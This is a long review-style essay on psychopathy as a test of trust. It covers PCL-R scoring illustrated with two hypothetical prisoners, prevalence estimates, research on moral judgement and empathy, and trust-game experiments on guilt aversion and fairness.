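# Psychopathy as a natural experiment in trusting people who lack typical moral emotions

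## What psychopathy is and how it is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines shallow emotion, a lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. People who score high on psychopathy usually know their society's rules, and some talk convincingly about remorse. But they appear to have little moral emotion, such as guilt, shame, remorse and compassion. These feelings concern the interests of others and can motivate moral conduct. If they also help to make people trustworthy, what happens when a parole board, court, employer or family has to deal with someone who has little of them?

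*“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) reviews research suggesting that people help others partly out of compassion, and avoid doing harm partly because they expect to feel guilty. Empathy also plays a part. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels without necessarily sharing it, while affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A swindler needs cognitive empathy but may do better without affective empathy. People who score high on psychopathy do seem to know right from wrong. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that they typically do as well as others or better on tests of abstract moral reasoning. Researchers still dispute how far they lack compassion, guilt and affective empathy.

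### From *The Mask of Sanity* to a checklist

Early in the nineteenth century, the French physician Philippe Pinel wrote of "insanity without delirium" in patients who were reckless and aggressive but whose minds seemed clear. The modern concept dates from 1941, when the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published *The Mask of Sanity*, a study of hospital patients. Noba's *Psychopathy*, a chapter in an online textbook, summarises the 16 criteria that Cleckley drew from his cases. Some are signs of apparent good health, such as charm, intelligence and a lack of nervousness, which make up the "mask" of the title. Others concern conduct, such as irresponsibility and failure to plan, or feeling, such as a lack of remorse and an inability to love. Cleckley did not think these patients were especially cruel or violent. He attributed most of the harm they did to impulsive selfishness, and his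 cases included professors, doctors and businessmen.

Writers concerned with criminals gave a harsher description of psychopathy. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed his rating scale in prisons, and the version he published in 1991, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), became the standard instrument. Hare kept Cleckley's emotional and behavioural signs and left out most of the signs of good adjustment. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that he also gave crime more weight than Cleckley had, with separate items for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's offences.

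The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), psychiatry's official manual, went further in the same direction. Its first two editions followed Cleckley, but the third replaced his concept with antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from observable conduct such as fighting, lying, stealing and irresponsibility. The editors wanted criteria that clinicians could apply reliably. The two labels describe different groups, although people often treat them as synonyms and the DSM has encouraged this. Berg and colleagues report that antisocial personality disorder is two to three times as common in prisons as psychopathy on the PCL-R. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, use a conservative estimate that a third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits. Studies of people with antisocial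 personality disorder therefore select participants mainly for breaking rules, regardless of how they feel about it.

Hare's checklist soon spread from research to courts and parole hearings. In an interview for The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen estimated that clinicians have used some version of it on hundreds of thousands of people suspected or convicted of crimes. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen argues that the science never supported the diagnosis and that the legal system should stop using it. But Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist, told the same outlet that Larsen has no compelling alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The dispute is mostly about whether a distinct disorder lies behind the scores, and one can ask whether people with high scores keep their word without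 settling it.

### How a rater scores the PCL-R

A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional files, and scores each of the 20 items 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), so totals range from 0 to 40. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual grouping of the items. Eight items on manipulation and lack of feeling make up Factor 1 (maximum 16), and ten items on impulsive lifestyle and antisocial history make up Factor 2 (maximum 20). Two items on sexual and marital history belong to neither factor but count towards the total.

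Daniel and Mark are hypothetical prisoners. Daniel talked pensioners out of their savings for a decade and had no trouble with the police before he was thirty. Mark has stolen cars and burgled houses since he was thirteen and has twice gone back to prison for breaking his release conditions.

| PCL-R item | Daniel | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor 1: interpersonal and affective** | | |
| Superficial charm | 2 | 0 |
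| Grandiose sense of self-worth | 2 | 0 |
| Pathological lying | 2 | 1 |
| Conning, manipulation | 2 | 1 |
| Lack of remorse or guilt | 2 | 1 |
| Shallow affect | 2 | 0 |
| Callousness, lack of empathy | 2 | 1 |
| Failure to accept responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| *Factor 1 score* | *15* | *5* |
| **Factor 2: lifestyle and antisocial** | | |
| Need for stimulation, proneness to boredom | 2 | 2 |
| Impulsivity | 1 | 2 |
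| Irresponsibility | 2 | 2 |
| Parasitic lifestyle | 2 | 1 |
| Lack of realistic long-term goals | 0 | 2 |
| Poor behavioural controls | 0 | 2 |
| Early behaviour problems | 0 | 2 |
| Juvenile delinquency | 0 | 2 |
| Revocation of conditional release | 0 | 2 |
| Criminal versatility | 1 | 1 |
| *Factor 2 score* | *8* | *18* |
| **In neither factor** | | |
| Promiscuous sexual behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Many short-term marital relationships | 1 | 1 |
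| **Total** | **25** | **25** |

Daniel and Mark have the same total score, but only Daniel resembles the guiltless person Cleckley described. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men, the median Factor 1 score was 7. Mark's score of 5 is below that, so he is an ordinary prisoner on the items that concern feeling.

Whether either man counts as a psychopath depends on the cut-off score, which often differs between Europe and North America. Hare's manual recommends 30, which neither man reaches. European researchers often use 25, and *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, a study of adolescents who had killed, notes that Scandinavian studies have often used 26. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* explains that the European cut-off is lower because European offenders score lower on average than North American ones.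 Among the 35 prisoners in the pilot study, one man scored 30 or more and four others scored from 25 to 29, so using 25 instead of 30 raises the count from one to five.

The choice of cut-off also changes who can qualify. The items outside Factor 1 add up to at most 24 points, so reaching 30 requires at least 6 points from the items on manipulation and feeling, while reaching 25 requires only 1. Such extreme profiles must be rare, but a lower cut-off lets in more people like Mark. There is no natural boundary that determines where the cut-off should be. Berg and colleagues report that some early studies seemed to find that psychopathy was a distinct category, but later ones mostly failed to replicate this and found differences of degree. Raters also disagree, especially about emotional traits.

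### Scales for people outside prison

Most people have no prison file, so researchers who study students, employees or the general public generally use self-report questionnaires. The common ones are the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R, 154 items) and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM, 58 items). Berg and colleagues report that total scores on such questionnaires correlate moderately to highly with ratings by observers and interviewers, even though manipulative people might be expected to describe themselves inaccurately.

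The questionnaires also measure somewhat different things, which is a bigger difficulty for the question of trust. The PPI-R has one large factor for fearlessness, social influence and immunity to stress, and another, uncorrelated with the first, for self-centred impulsivity. The TriPM has separate scales for boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Being calm and socially confident can raise someone's total score on either test, but it isn't evidence that they lack guilt. Meanness, which covers deficient empathy and exploitation of others, comes closest to measuring a lack of moral emotions. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) gave the TriPM to 289 adults chosen to match the US population. They found that boldness and disinhibition were associated with criminal behaviour, while meanness was not. This is only one modest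 sample, but it is a reason not to assume that the coldest people are the ones who break the law.

Two further terms extend the concept beyond adult offenders. Callous-unemotional traits are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion in children and adolescents. Parents or teachers usually rate them, for example on the 20-item Antisocial Process Screening Device for ages 6 to 13, which separates these traits from impulsiveness and conduct problems. Subclinical psychopathy means raised psychopathic traits, often chiefly those of Factor 1, in people below any diagnostic threshold. Nerantzi has this type in mind when she describes someone who lacks empathy and remorse but is strategic and self-controlled. Some researchers, however, apply the term to anyone with a PCL-R score of 25 or more, which many European researchers use as the cutoff for psychopathy itself.

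### How common it is

Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Prevalence in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The pooled estimate was 1.2% with the PCL-R or its shorter screening version and 5.4% with other instruments.

The evidence does not quite establish that questionnaires exaggerate the rate of psychopathy fourfold, because the type of instrument was confounded with the type of sample. Questionnaire studies drew heavily on university students, who had a rate of 8.1%, compared with 1.9% in community samples. (The even higher rate among company employees rests on three studies.) When the analysis accounted for sample type, the effect of the instrument just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Some of the thresholds also largely determine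 the rate in advance. Three of the 15 studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above a scale's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of the reference population will score that high, whatever those people are like.

A later Spanish study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), gave lower figures of around 0.55% for clinical psychopathy and 1.65% for subclinical psychopathy. It translated four models of psychopathy into the terms of a general personality test that 682 adults had taken between 2002 and 2004. The clinical figure is rough because it amounts to about four people in a sample of that size, and the volunteers were friends and relatives of psychology students. Still, it is close to a British estimate, cited by Chinchilla and colleagues, that people with psychopathy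 made up 0.7% of the population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years.

In the PCL-R manual's North American samples, 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more. *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* reports that 7.49% of 590 forensic patients met the same cut-off. The base rate, meaning how common a condition is in the group being judged, is therefore more than ten times higher in a parole board's caseload than in the general public.

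### What would make it a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare what happens to groups of people who differ in one important respect because of events outside the researchers' control. John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London is the classic case. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets, one of them from a stretch of the Thames polluted by sewage, and Snow compared the deaths among their customers. It would be unethical to raise a random half of a group of children to feel no guilt, but some adults seem to feel very little, and institutions deal with them every day.

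For the comparison to work as Snow's did, high and low scorers would have to differ in moral emotion, not just in reputation or manner. They would also have to be otherwise similar and face the same institution, as Snow's households shared a street. Finally, researchers would have to measure an outcome, such as money returned or a new conviction, rather than rely on impressions of sincerity, because a manipulative person can seem sincere.

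*Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* describes a common problem with samples from prisons and psychiatric hospitals: researchers cannot easily tell a core feature of psychopathy from an effect of living in an institution. They can reduce this problem by comparing prisoners with other prisoners instead of with students, since both groups have then lived in an institution.

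The main confound is in the PCL-R itself. Factor 1 and Factor 2 correlate at about 0.5, so a group of people with little guilt will usually also be more impulsive and have longer records. If such a group does badly on parole, coldness may play no part. Raters also draw part of the score from criminal files, and *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* notes that they can produce reliable ratings from comprehensive files alone. Mark gets two points for having broken his release conditions, so if his total score then predicts another breach, the prediction rests partly on the earlier one. Berg and colleagues think much of the link between psychopathy scores and later violence exists because the scores include past aggression, not because of anything peculiar to psychopathy. Researchers can address this by reporting the factors separately or by using the three-factor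 model described in *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, which drops almost all the items on criminality and treats crime as a possible consequence of the personality.

Even a clean comparison would test only one basis for trust, the feeling that psychopathy is supposed to remove. A borrower with that feeling repays a friend because cheating him would hurt. Reputation can lead someone who feels nothing to repay too, provided that he wants to borrow again and other lenders will hear about a default. Sanctions punish betrayal, for example with a fine or a return to prison. They might work less well here, because people scoring high on psychopathy are slow in laboratory tasks to learn which responses bring punishment, though Berg and colleagues note that they can learn when they have a reason to, such as losing money.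 Monitoring by a supervising officer or an auditor makes betrayal easier to detect. Finally, the person deciding whether to trust someone can consult their behavioural record before taking any risk. This record is what they are documented to have done, as distinct from what they say or appear to feel.

Settings differ in which of these they offer. In an anonymous game played once for money, a player who keeps everything faces no penalty and no gossip, so any sharing has to come almost entirely from feeling. A prisoner on conditional release has been let out before the end of his sentence. An officer supervises him, he can be sent back to prison, and the parole board has already read his file.

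## Whether guilt and empathy are really missing

All of this assumes that people who score high on psychopathy feel less guilt and empathy than others, which the PCL-R can't establish by itself. A rater who gives Daniel two points for lack of remorse has inferred the missing feeling from listening to him and reading about the pensioners. Researchers needed a different kind of evidence, and some began by asking offenders which acts are wrong.

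### Telling moral rules from conventions

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave offenders a task that developmental psychologists had designed for children. As Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, a child hears about several kinds of misbehaviour and says whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three reliably answer that talking in class would then be fine, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair would not. Talking in class breaks a convention, which an authority can waive, whereas hitting breaks a moral rule, which people usually justify by the harm to the victim.

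Blair suggested that people learn to separate moral rules from conventions through a mechanism that responds to signs of distress. He compared it to a mechanism in various social species that makes an animal stop attacking when the loser of a fight signals submission. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, finds this unpleasant, and comes to think of hitting as bad whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Without the mechanism, he could still learn that hitting is against the rules, but only in the way that drivers learn where they may not park. Blair therefore predicted that psychopathic offenders would not separate moral rules from conventions, and those in his small sample did not.

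Blair's participants failed, though, by tending to say that every transgression would be wrong no matter who allowed it. If they saw all rules as conventions, like parking rules, they should have said that hitting is fine with permission. In an example from Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, they would typically judge wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be as bad as hitting the waiter. Blair thought they answered this way because they were in custody and wanted to look reformed. He may well be right, but then their answers are evidence of what they thought would impress him, and only weak evidence of how they tell right from wrong. Cima and colleagues add that the scenarios were written for children, and that young offenders with psychopathic traits made the opposite mistake, calling most things permissible. It is hard to see how one emotional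 deficit would produce both mistakes.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong even if no rule forbade them. This removed the incentive to condemn everything, because each prisoner had to choose which half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the list, but IQ and scores on some narrower groups of checklist items did. The researchers concluded that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

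Levy objects that the new version asked prisoners to predict which acts most people would call wrong, whereas Blair had asked offenders for their own view. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a culture whose morality she doesn't share. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the items belonged in each category also made the task easier. And prisoners with higher scores on the affective items, such as callousness and shallow affect, did do somewhat worse.

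Levy's objection is serious if the question is whether these men hold moral beliefs. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that total psychopathy scores don't predict how well prisoners can work out what other people condemn. Someone who can work that out knows enough to talk convincingly about remorse.

### Judging a dilemma and caring about it

Cima and colleagues used moral dilemmas instead. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one dilemma, a bystander can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. In the other, the bystander can save them by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push, although each kills one person and saves five. A common explanation is that the thought of pushing the man upsets people. If so, someone with little emotion should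 see less difference between the two.

The researchers put 21 such dilemmas to 14 patients at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre who had scored 26 or more on the PCL-R, 23 other offenders there and 35 men from the general population. All three groups accepted impersonal harms, such as flipping the switch, more often than personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). A stress test gave some independent evidence of emotional flatness, since the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in both comparison groups but not in the high scorers.

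"Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care" has better support for its first claim than for its second. The researchers didn't measure whether the men with high psychopathy scores cared. They inferred indifference from the men's serious crimes, but the other 23 offenders, who supposedly cared more, had committed serious crimes too. With only 14 high scorers, the study could also have missed a fair-sized difference in moral judgment. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, the high scorers approved of the harm 20% to 40% more often.

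*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, comes closer to showing that people can know an act is wrong without caring. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. However, the choices were hypothetical, and most of the students had no history of seriously harming others.

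In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants and found a small correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of people above the median on psychopathy would also be above the median on atypical judgement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, and the second figure was not statistically significant. These correlations may be too high, because the published studies averaged 0.18 and the seven unpublished ones only 0.03.

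The analysis also counted being more willing to sacrifice one person for several as an atypical response to the dilemmas. Many moral philosophers would defend that choice, so it is weak evidence of a failure to understand morality. The analysis didn't include Blair's task, so it can't settle the argument about conventions either.

A small average can hide larger effects in opposite directions. Hauser and colleagues found that the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting associations with moral decisions, which partly cancel out in a total score. Anxiety seems to matter too. In one of the studies that Marshall and colleagues pooled, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 48 prisoners and found that high scorers with little anxiety were more willing to accept personal harms for the greater good. High scorers with more anxiety did not differ significantly from other prisoners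 on those dilemmas.

The differences look clearer when researchers ask about suffering instead of abstract principles. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) used questionnaires with 222 male offenders and found that those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Marshall and colleagues' second analysis, which covered questionnaires of this type and 4,294 participants, found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that trolley problems are the wrong test because a person can solve them by reasoning alone. In its community samples, psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing other people distress. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report abnormal judgements about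 accidental harm, where nobody meant any wrong and there is little to object to except the victim's suffering.

### Empathy on request

Brain imaging lets researchers study empathy without relying on what people say about themselves. When most people watch someone else get hurt, some of the same brain regions become active as when they are in pain themselves. Neuroscientists call these responses vicarious activations and treat them as a rough measure of affective empathy.

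*Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert et al., 2013) compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the procedure. Participants lay in a scanner and watched short film clips of one hand touching another lovingly, painfully, dismissively or neutrally. The researchers first asked them only to watch the clips as they would a favourite film, and later to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling. In another part of the experiment, participants experienced similar touches themselves, which showed the researchers which brain regions to examine.

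During ordinary viewing, the offenders' vicarious activations were weaker than the comparison group's. Instructions to empathise made the gap much smaller. The offenders apparently did not empathise by default but could, at least to some extent, when asked.

Failing to empathise without prompting is different from being unable to empathise. If Daniel could not share a pensioner's distress at all, no instruction would change that. If he can but doesn't, the problem lies in his attention or his motives, which might respond to circumstances. Whether practice could make the response a habit is a question for research on treatment. The capacity to empathise would have been little help to the pensioners, since nobody was there to tell Daniel to imagine their feelings when he picked up the phone. If he could empathise when it suited him, that may even have made him a better swindler.

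Eighteen offenders is a small sample, and the review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because active brain regions are not the same thing as a shared feeling. An imaging study by Jean Decety and colleagues, also from 2013, supports the opposite view, stating in its title that "imagining another in pain does not evoke empathy" in people with psychopathy. According to Neuroscience News, Decety's team suggested that imagining oneself in pain may provoke a stronger reaction, and that therapists could start from there with some patients. The results may therefore depend a good deal on what researchers ask people to imagine.

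The pattern isn't unique to psychopathy either. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting that autistic people's vicarious activations can also be relatively normal when they are told to empathise and abnormal when they are not. Autistic people are not known for exploiting others, so weak spontaneous empathy on a brain scan is a poor guide to how someone will treat people.

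### Fear, distress and guilt

Other research concerns fear. In a conditioning experiment, the researcher repeatedly shows a neutral picture just before something unpleasant, such as a mild shock, until the picture alone makes people sweat. In a startle experiment, most people blink harder at a burst of noise if they are looking at something threatening. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, draws on evidence that people scoring high on psychopathy respond weakly in experiments like these. He connects this with his theory of morality. If a victim's distress works like a mild punishment, a child who learns little from punishment will also learn little from other people's distress.

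The connection is plausible, but weak fear can exist without weak compassion. Many people who are hard to frighten, such as good firefighters, risk their lives for strangers. Evidence about reactions to other people's distress is more relevant, but some of it is weak. Several studies found that people scoring high on psychopathy had particular trouble recognising fearful or sad faces. But when Wilson, Juodis and Porter pooled 22 studies of emotion recognition in 2011, the overall impairment was very small. Recognising an expression also involves cognitive empathy, so even a large impairment would not show that someone fails to share other people's feelings.

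Guilt is harder to study than fear because it has no equivalent of the startle blink. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* shows one approach.

In one study, 32 men from the community imagined getting something they wanted in a way that left either another person or themselves worse off. They expected to feel about equally upset in the two cases (4.76 and 4.75 on average), but guiltier when the other person was worse off (5.50 against 3.57). The method separates guilt from general unhappiness, but it still relies on people's own ratings, and a manipulative person can claim guilt that he doesn't feel. In games played for money, experimenters can at least check such claims against what people pay.

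Self-reports can also mislead in the other direction. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own emotions. A man with alexithymia might sleep badly for a week after hurting a friend and still honestly answer that he felt no guilt. He would seem to have a psychopathic lack of feeling, although he has the feeling and can't name it. Alexithymia and psychopathy are different conditions, and one person can have both. Researchers who use a questionnaire that measures only psychopathy can't distinguish an absent emotion from an unrecognised one.

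### The case that the deficits are unproven

In 2020, Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research that used Hare's checklists and found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence of observable deficits" in moral judgement, as quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology. Larsen's *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) presents the argument to a wider public. According to UChicago News, the popular assumptions at issue are that psychopaths are unusually dangerous, that they are untreatable and that their disorder is biological. Larsen describes the book as partly "criminal justice activism".

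The critics have a strong case on moral judgement. Marshall and colleagues, who are not hostile to the concept of psychopathy, also concluded that their results count against a pronounced moral deficit. But inconsistent evidence of a deficit doesn't show that psychopaths have normal feelings. Studies with 14 or 18 high scorers will produce inconsistent results even if there is a real, moderate difference. A person can also judge dilemmas like everyone else while feeling much less about them, as Cima and colleagues think psychopaths do.

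The study that Ethical Psychology excerpts criticizes the 2020 review for considering only traditional dilemmas, which don't separate people's motives. Someone who agrees to push the man off the footbridge may care a lot about the five people on the track, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer doing something to doing nothing. The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, separates these motives by varying the dilemmas. Acting does more good than harm in some versions but not in others, and a moral norm sometimes forbids the action and sometimes requires it. When tested this way, people with elevated psychopathic traits differed substantially from others, above all in following moral norms less.

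They may not know the norms quite as well, either. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, describes an experiment in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. This is a reason to call their knowledge of rules largely intact rather than perfect, though online workers with raised questionnaire scores may not resemble prisoners with high PCL-R scores.

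More recent arguments have been partly about crime. Larsen told The Marshall Project that Cleckley had also faced scepticism, and was frustrated until his death that researchers would not accept the idea or could not agree on a definition. Richards's reply about the few people who commit so many crimes doesn't show whether those people feel guilt. The same is true of the public health case that Chinchilla and colleagues made in 2026, so far as it rests on violence, and of *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review that ranks psychopathy among the strongest predictors of dangerousness in psychopathology. Psychopathy scores could predict violence well even if Larsen were right about the emotions.

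### What may be assumed

Anyone deciding whether to trust a person with a high psychopathy score can assume that he knows the rules. He can probably explain which acts other people condemn and why. So a fluent account of what he did wrong is poor evidence that he feels bad about it, though it isn't evidence that he doesn't.

We can also reasonably expect high scorers to feel less guilt and spontaneous empathy on average, because studies find that they have weaker concern about harm, vicarious activations and responses to threat. None of these measures guilt directly, and the studies are often small, so the evidence supports a reduction in these emotions better than a complete absence.

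The average is a poor guide to any one person. Again assuming bell curves, a correlation of −0.26 means that about 42% of people above the median on psychopathy would also be above the median on concern about harm. Groups of offenders with high PCL-R scores are more extreme, but they are also mixed, and some members will be more like Mark than like Daniel.

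## Repaying trust in laboratory games

Experimenters can use a trust game to test directly whether someone will give back money he could keep, which raters can't tell from judging whether he seems remorseful. One player gives money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, used a version of the trust game in which the experimenter gives an investor €10. She sends any whole number of euros to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies that amount by four, and the trustee returns as much or as little as he likes. If she sends €5, he receives €20. If he then returns €10, she finishes with €15 and he has €10, so both are richer than if she had sent nothing. If he returns nothing, she has €5 and he has €20.

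A trustee who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again should return nothing, so an investor who foresees this should send nothing. In practice, investors usually send something and trustees usually return some of it, as Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016) note in *Take the Money and Run*.

Investors may also dislike betrayal itself, apart from the money they lose. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes an experiment in which people trusted 63% of the time when a computer picked the outcome at random, but only 49% when another person chose it. However, the effect came mainly from the men, and another experiment produced contrary evidence.

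### Putting a price on guilt

Guilt aversion is the tendency to meet others' expectations in order to avoid the guilt of disappointing them. Economists write it as a short formula:

satisfaction = own payoff − *g* × shortfall

The shortfall is how far the trustee's return falls below what he believes the investor expects, or zero if he returns at least that much. The guilt weight *g* measures how much he minds each euro of shortfall, relative to how much he values a euro for himself. Suppose he holds €20 and believes the investor expects €8 back.

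| He returns | He keeps | Shortfall | Satisfaction if *g* = 0.5 | Satisfaction if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €20 | €8 | 16 | 4 |
| €4 | €16 | €4 | 14 | 8 |
| €8 | €12 | €0 | 12 | 12 |
| €10 | €10 | €0 | 10 | 10 |

He does best by returning nothing if guilt has a weight of 0.5 and exactly €8 if it has a weight of 2, with the switch at a weight of 1. His belief about her expectations is the same in both cases, so knowing what she expects makes no difference unless he minds letting her down enough. He never returns €10, because in this model people feel guilty about disappointing others, not about ending up with more than them.

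Gong and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, as (1 − θ) × own payoff − θ × shortfall, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The table's weights of 0.5 and 2 correspond to θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, and the tipping point is θ = 0.5.

Some trust games give the trustee only two options, and the guilt weight above which he cooperates then depends on the payoffs. In an example from *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*, a player gets 910 by betraying his partner and 650 by cooperating, while the partner gets 220 if betrayed and 780 if not. If the player thinks his partner was 80% sure of cooperation, betrayal leaves the partner 448 short of what he expected (80% of the 560 difference). The player gains only 260 by betraying, so he will cooperate if his guilt weight is above about 0.58 (260/448).

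### Knowing what the investor expects

Gong and colleagues recruited 66 people at a Dutch university and analysed the results of 63 of them, 50 of whom were women. Each participant played the trustee for 30 rounds and saw a photograph of the investor each time. Before returning any money, participants estimated how much the investor expected back. Afterwards they rated how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. They also completed two psychopathy questionnaires, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) and a short form of the Self-Report Psychopathy scale.

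On average, investors expected to get back 39% of the multiplied money, trustees thought they expected 44%, and trustees returned 36%. Trustees' PPI scores were not significantly correlated with what they thought investors expected (r = 0.11). But trustees with higher PPI scores tended to make choices that were best fitted by a lower guilt weight (r = −0.28, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.03). They also tended to say they would have felt less guilty about returning less money (r = −0.33). This pattern is consistent with high scorers understanding what others want from them but not caring much about it.

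The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in guilt weights. The correlation of 0.11 concerns how much trustees thought investors expected, not how accurate they were, so it doesn't quite establish that high scorers read investors as well as everyone else. The average fitted guilt weight (θ) was 0.43, and someone with that weight who followed the formula exactly would have kept everything. The researchers allowed for some randomness in people's choices, which can explain why such people returned money, but the weights are better for ranking people than for predicting how much anyone will return.

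High scorers did not clearly return less money, either. The correlation between total PPI score and the amount returned was −0.22, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The clearest link was with fearless dominance (r = −0.26), the factor for calm and social confidence. People with these traits can still feel plenty of guilt. The main analysis includes no results for the PPI's separate coldheartedness scale.

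The other questionnaire showed none of these links. Its correlation with the amount returned was 0.00, and the researchers dropped it before they analysed the guilt weights. They point out that they had deliberately recruited people with very high and very low PPI scores, most of whom scored low on the other scale. That is a reasonable explanation, but choosing extreme scorers also tends to enlarge correlations, so the PPI results are probably stronger than they would be in an ordinary group of students.

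Even if high scorers do return less, the missing feeling might not be guilt. An investor who sends €5, which becomes €20, needs €7.50 back (37.5%) to end up with as much as the trustee. Investors in the Dutch study expected to get back 39% on average, so a trustee who wants to avoid disappointing the investor will return almost the same amount as one who just likes equal shares.

*Moral strategies and psychopathic traits* (2021) used the Hidden Multiplier Trust Game, which is designed to separate these motives. Only the trustee knows how much the money has grown. Suppose the investor sends €5, thinks it has become €20 and expects €8 back, but it has become €30. A trustee who only wants to avoid disappointing her returns €8, while one who wants both to finish with the same amount returns €12.50.

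Among 86 healthy people, those with more psychopathic traits returned less money. In the study's model, this reflected a weaker sense of fairness, which was associated with the affective traits, rather than weaker guilt. The study used a version of the questionnaire that had shown no association in the Dutch study. The results make it harder to treat a low return as a measure of guilt, although the investor loses the same amount whichever motive is missing.

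### Fair shares in prison

*Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game* (Rosenberger, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2019) compared 25 violent offenders in an Austrian prison with 23 other men of similar age, education and intelligence. Each man played the trustee for 20 rounds. He thought the investor was another person, but the researchers had programmed the investments to respond roughly tit for tat. The investor started each round with 20 units, and the experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent.

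The researchers called a return fair only if both players finished the round with equal profits. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and has to return 10, which leaves each with 20. By this standard, the offenders made fair returns in 12.6% of rounds and the other men in 22%. Offenders in the upper half on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial items, made fair returns in 7.5% of rounds, compared with 19.2% for those in the lower half. Factor 1, which covers manipulation and lack of feeling, made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to be the factor that mattered.

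A return of 11 units was as unfair as a return of 9, so the other 92.5% of the impulsive men's rounds included generous returns as well as selfish ones. Their most common choice left the investor better off than themselves. When they favoured themselves, they returned less than other offenders. But the offenders as a group earned about the same as the non-offenders (357 and 348 units), and neither factor predicted earnings.

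Rosenberger and colleagues suspect that the generous returns were part of a manipulative strategy, but acknowledge that they have no data to show this. Carelessness seems at least as likely. Factor 2 includes impulsivity and proneness to boredom, and the trust game was always the last of four tasks. Working out an exactly even split 20 times takes some arithmetic and patience. The comparison is also slightly too favourable to the non-offenders, because the researchers excluded two who had returned nothing. Including these men would lower the non-offenders' rate from 22% to about 20%.

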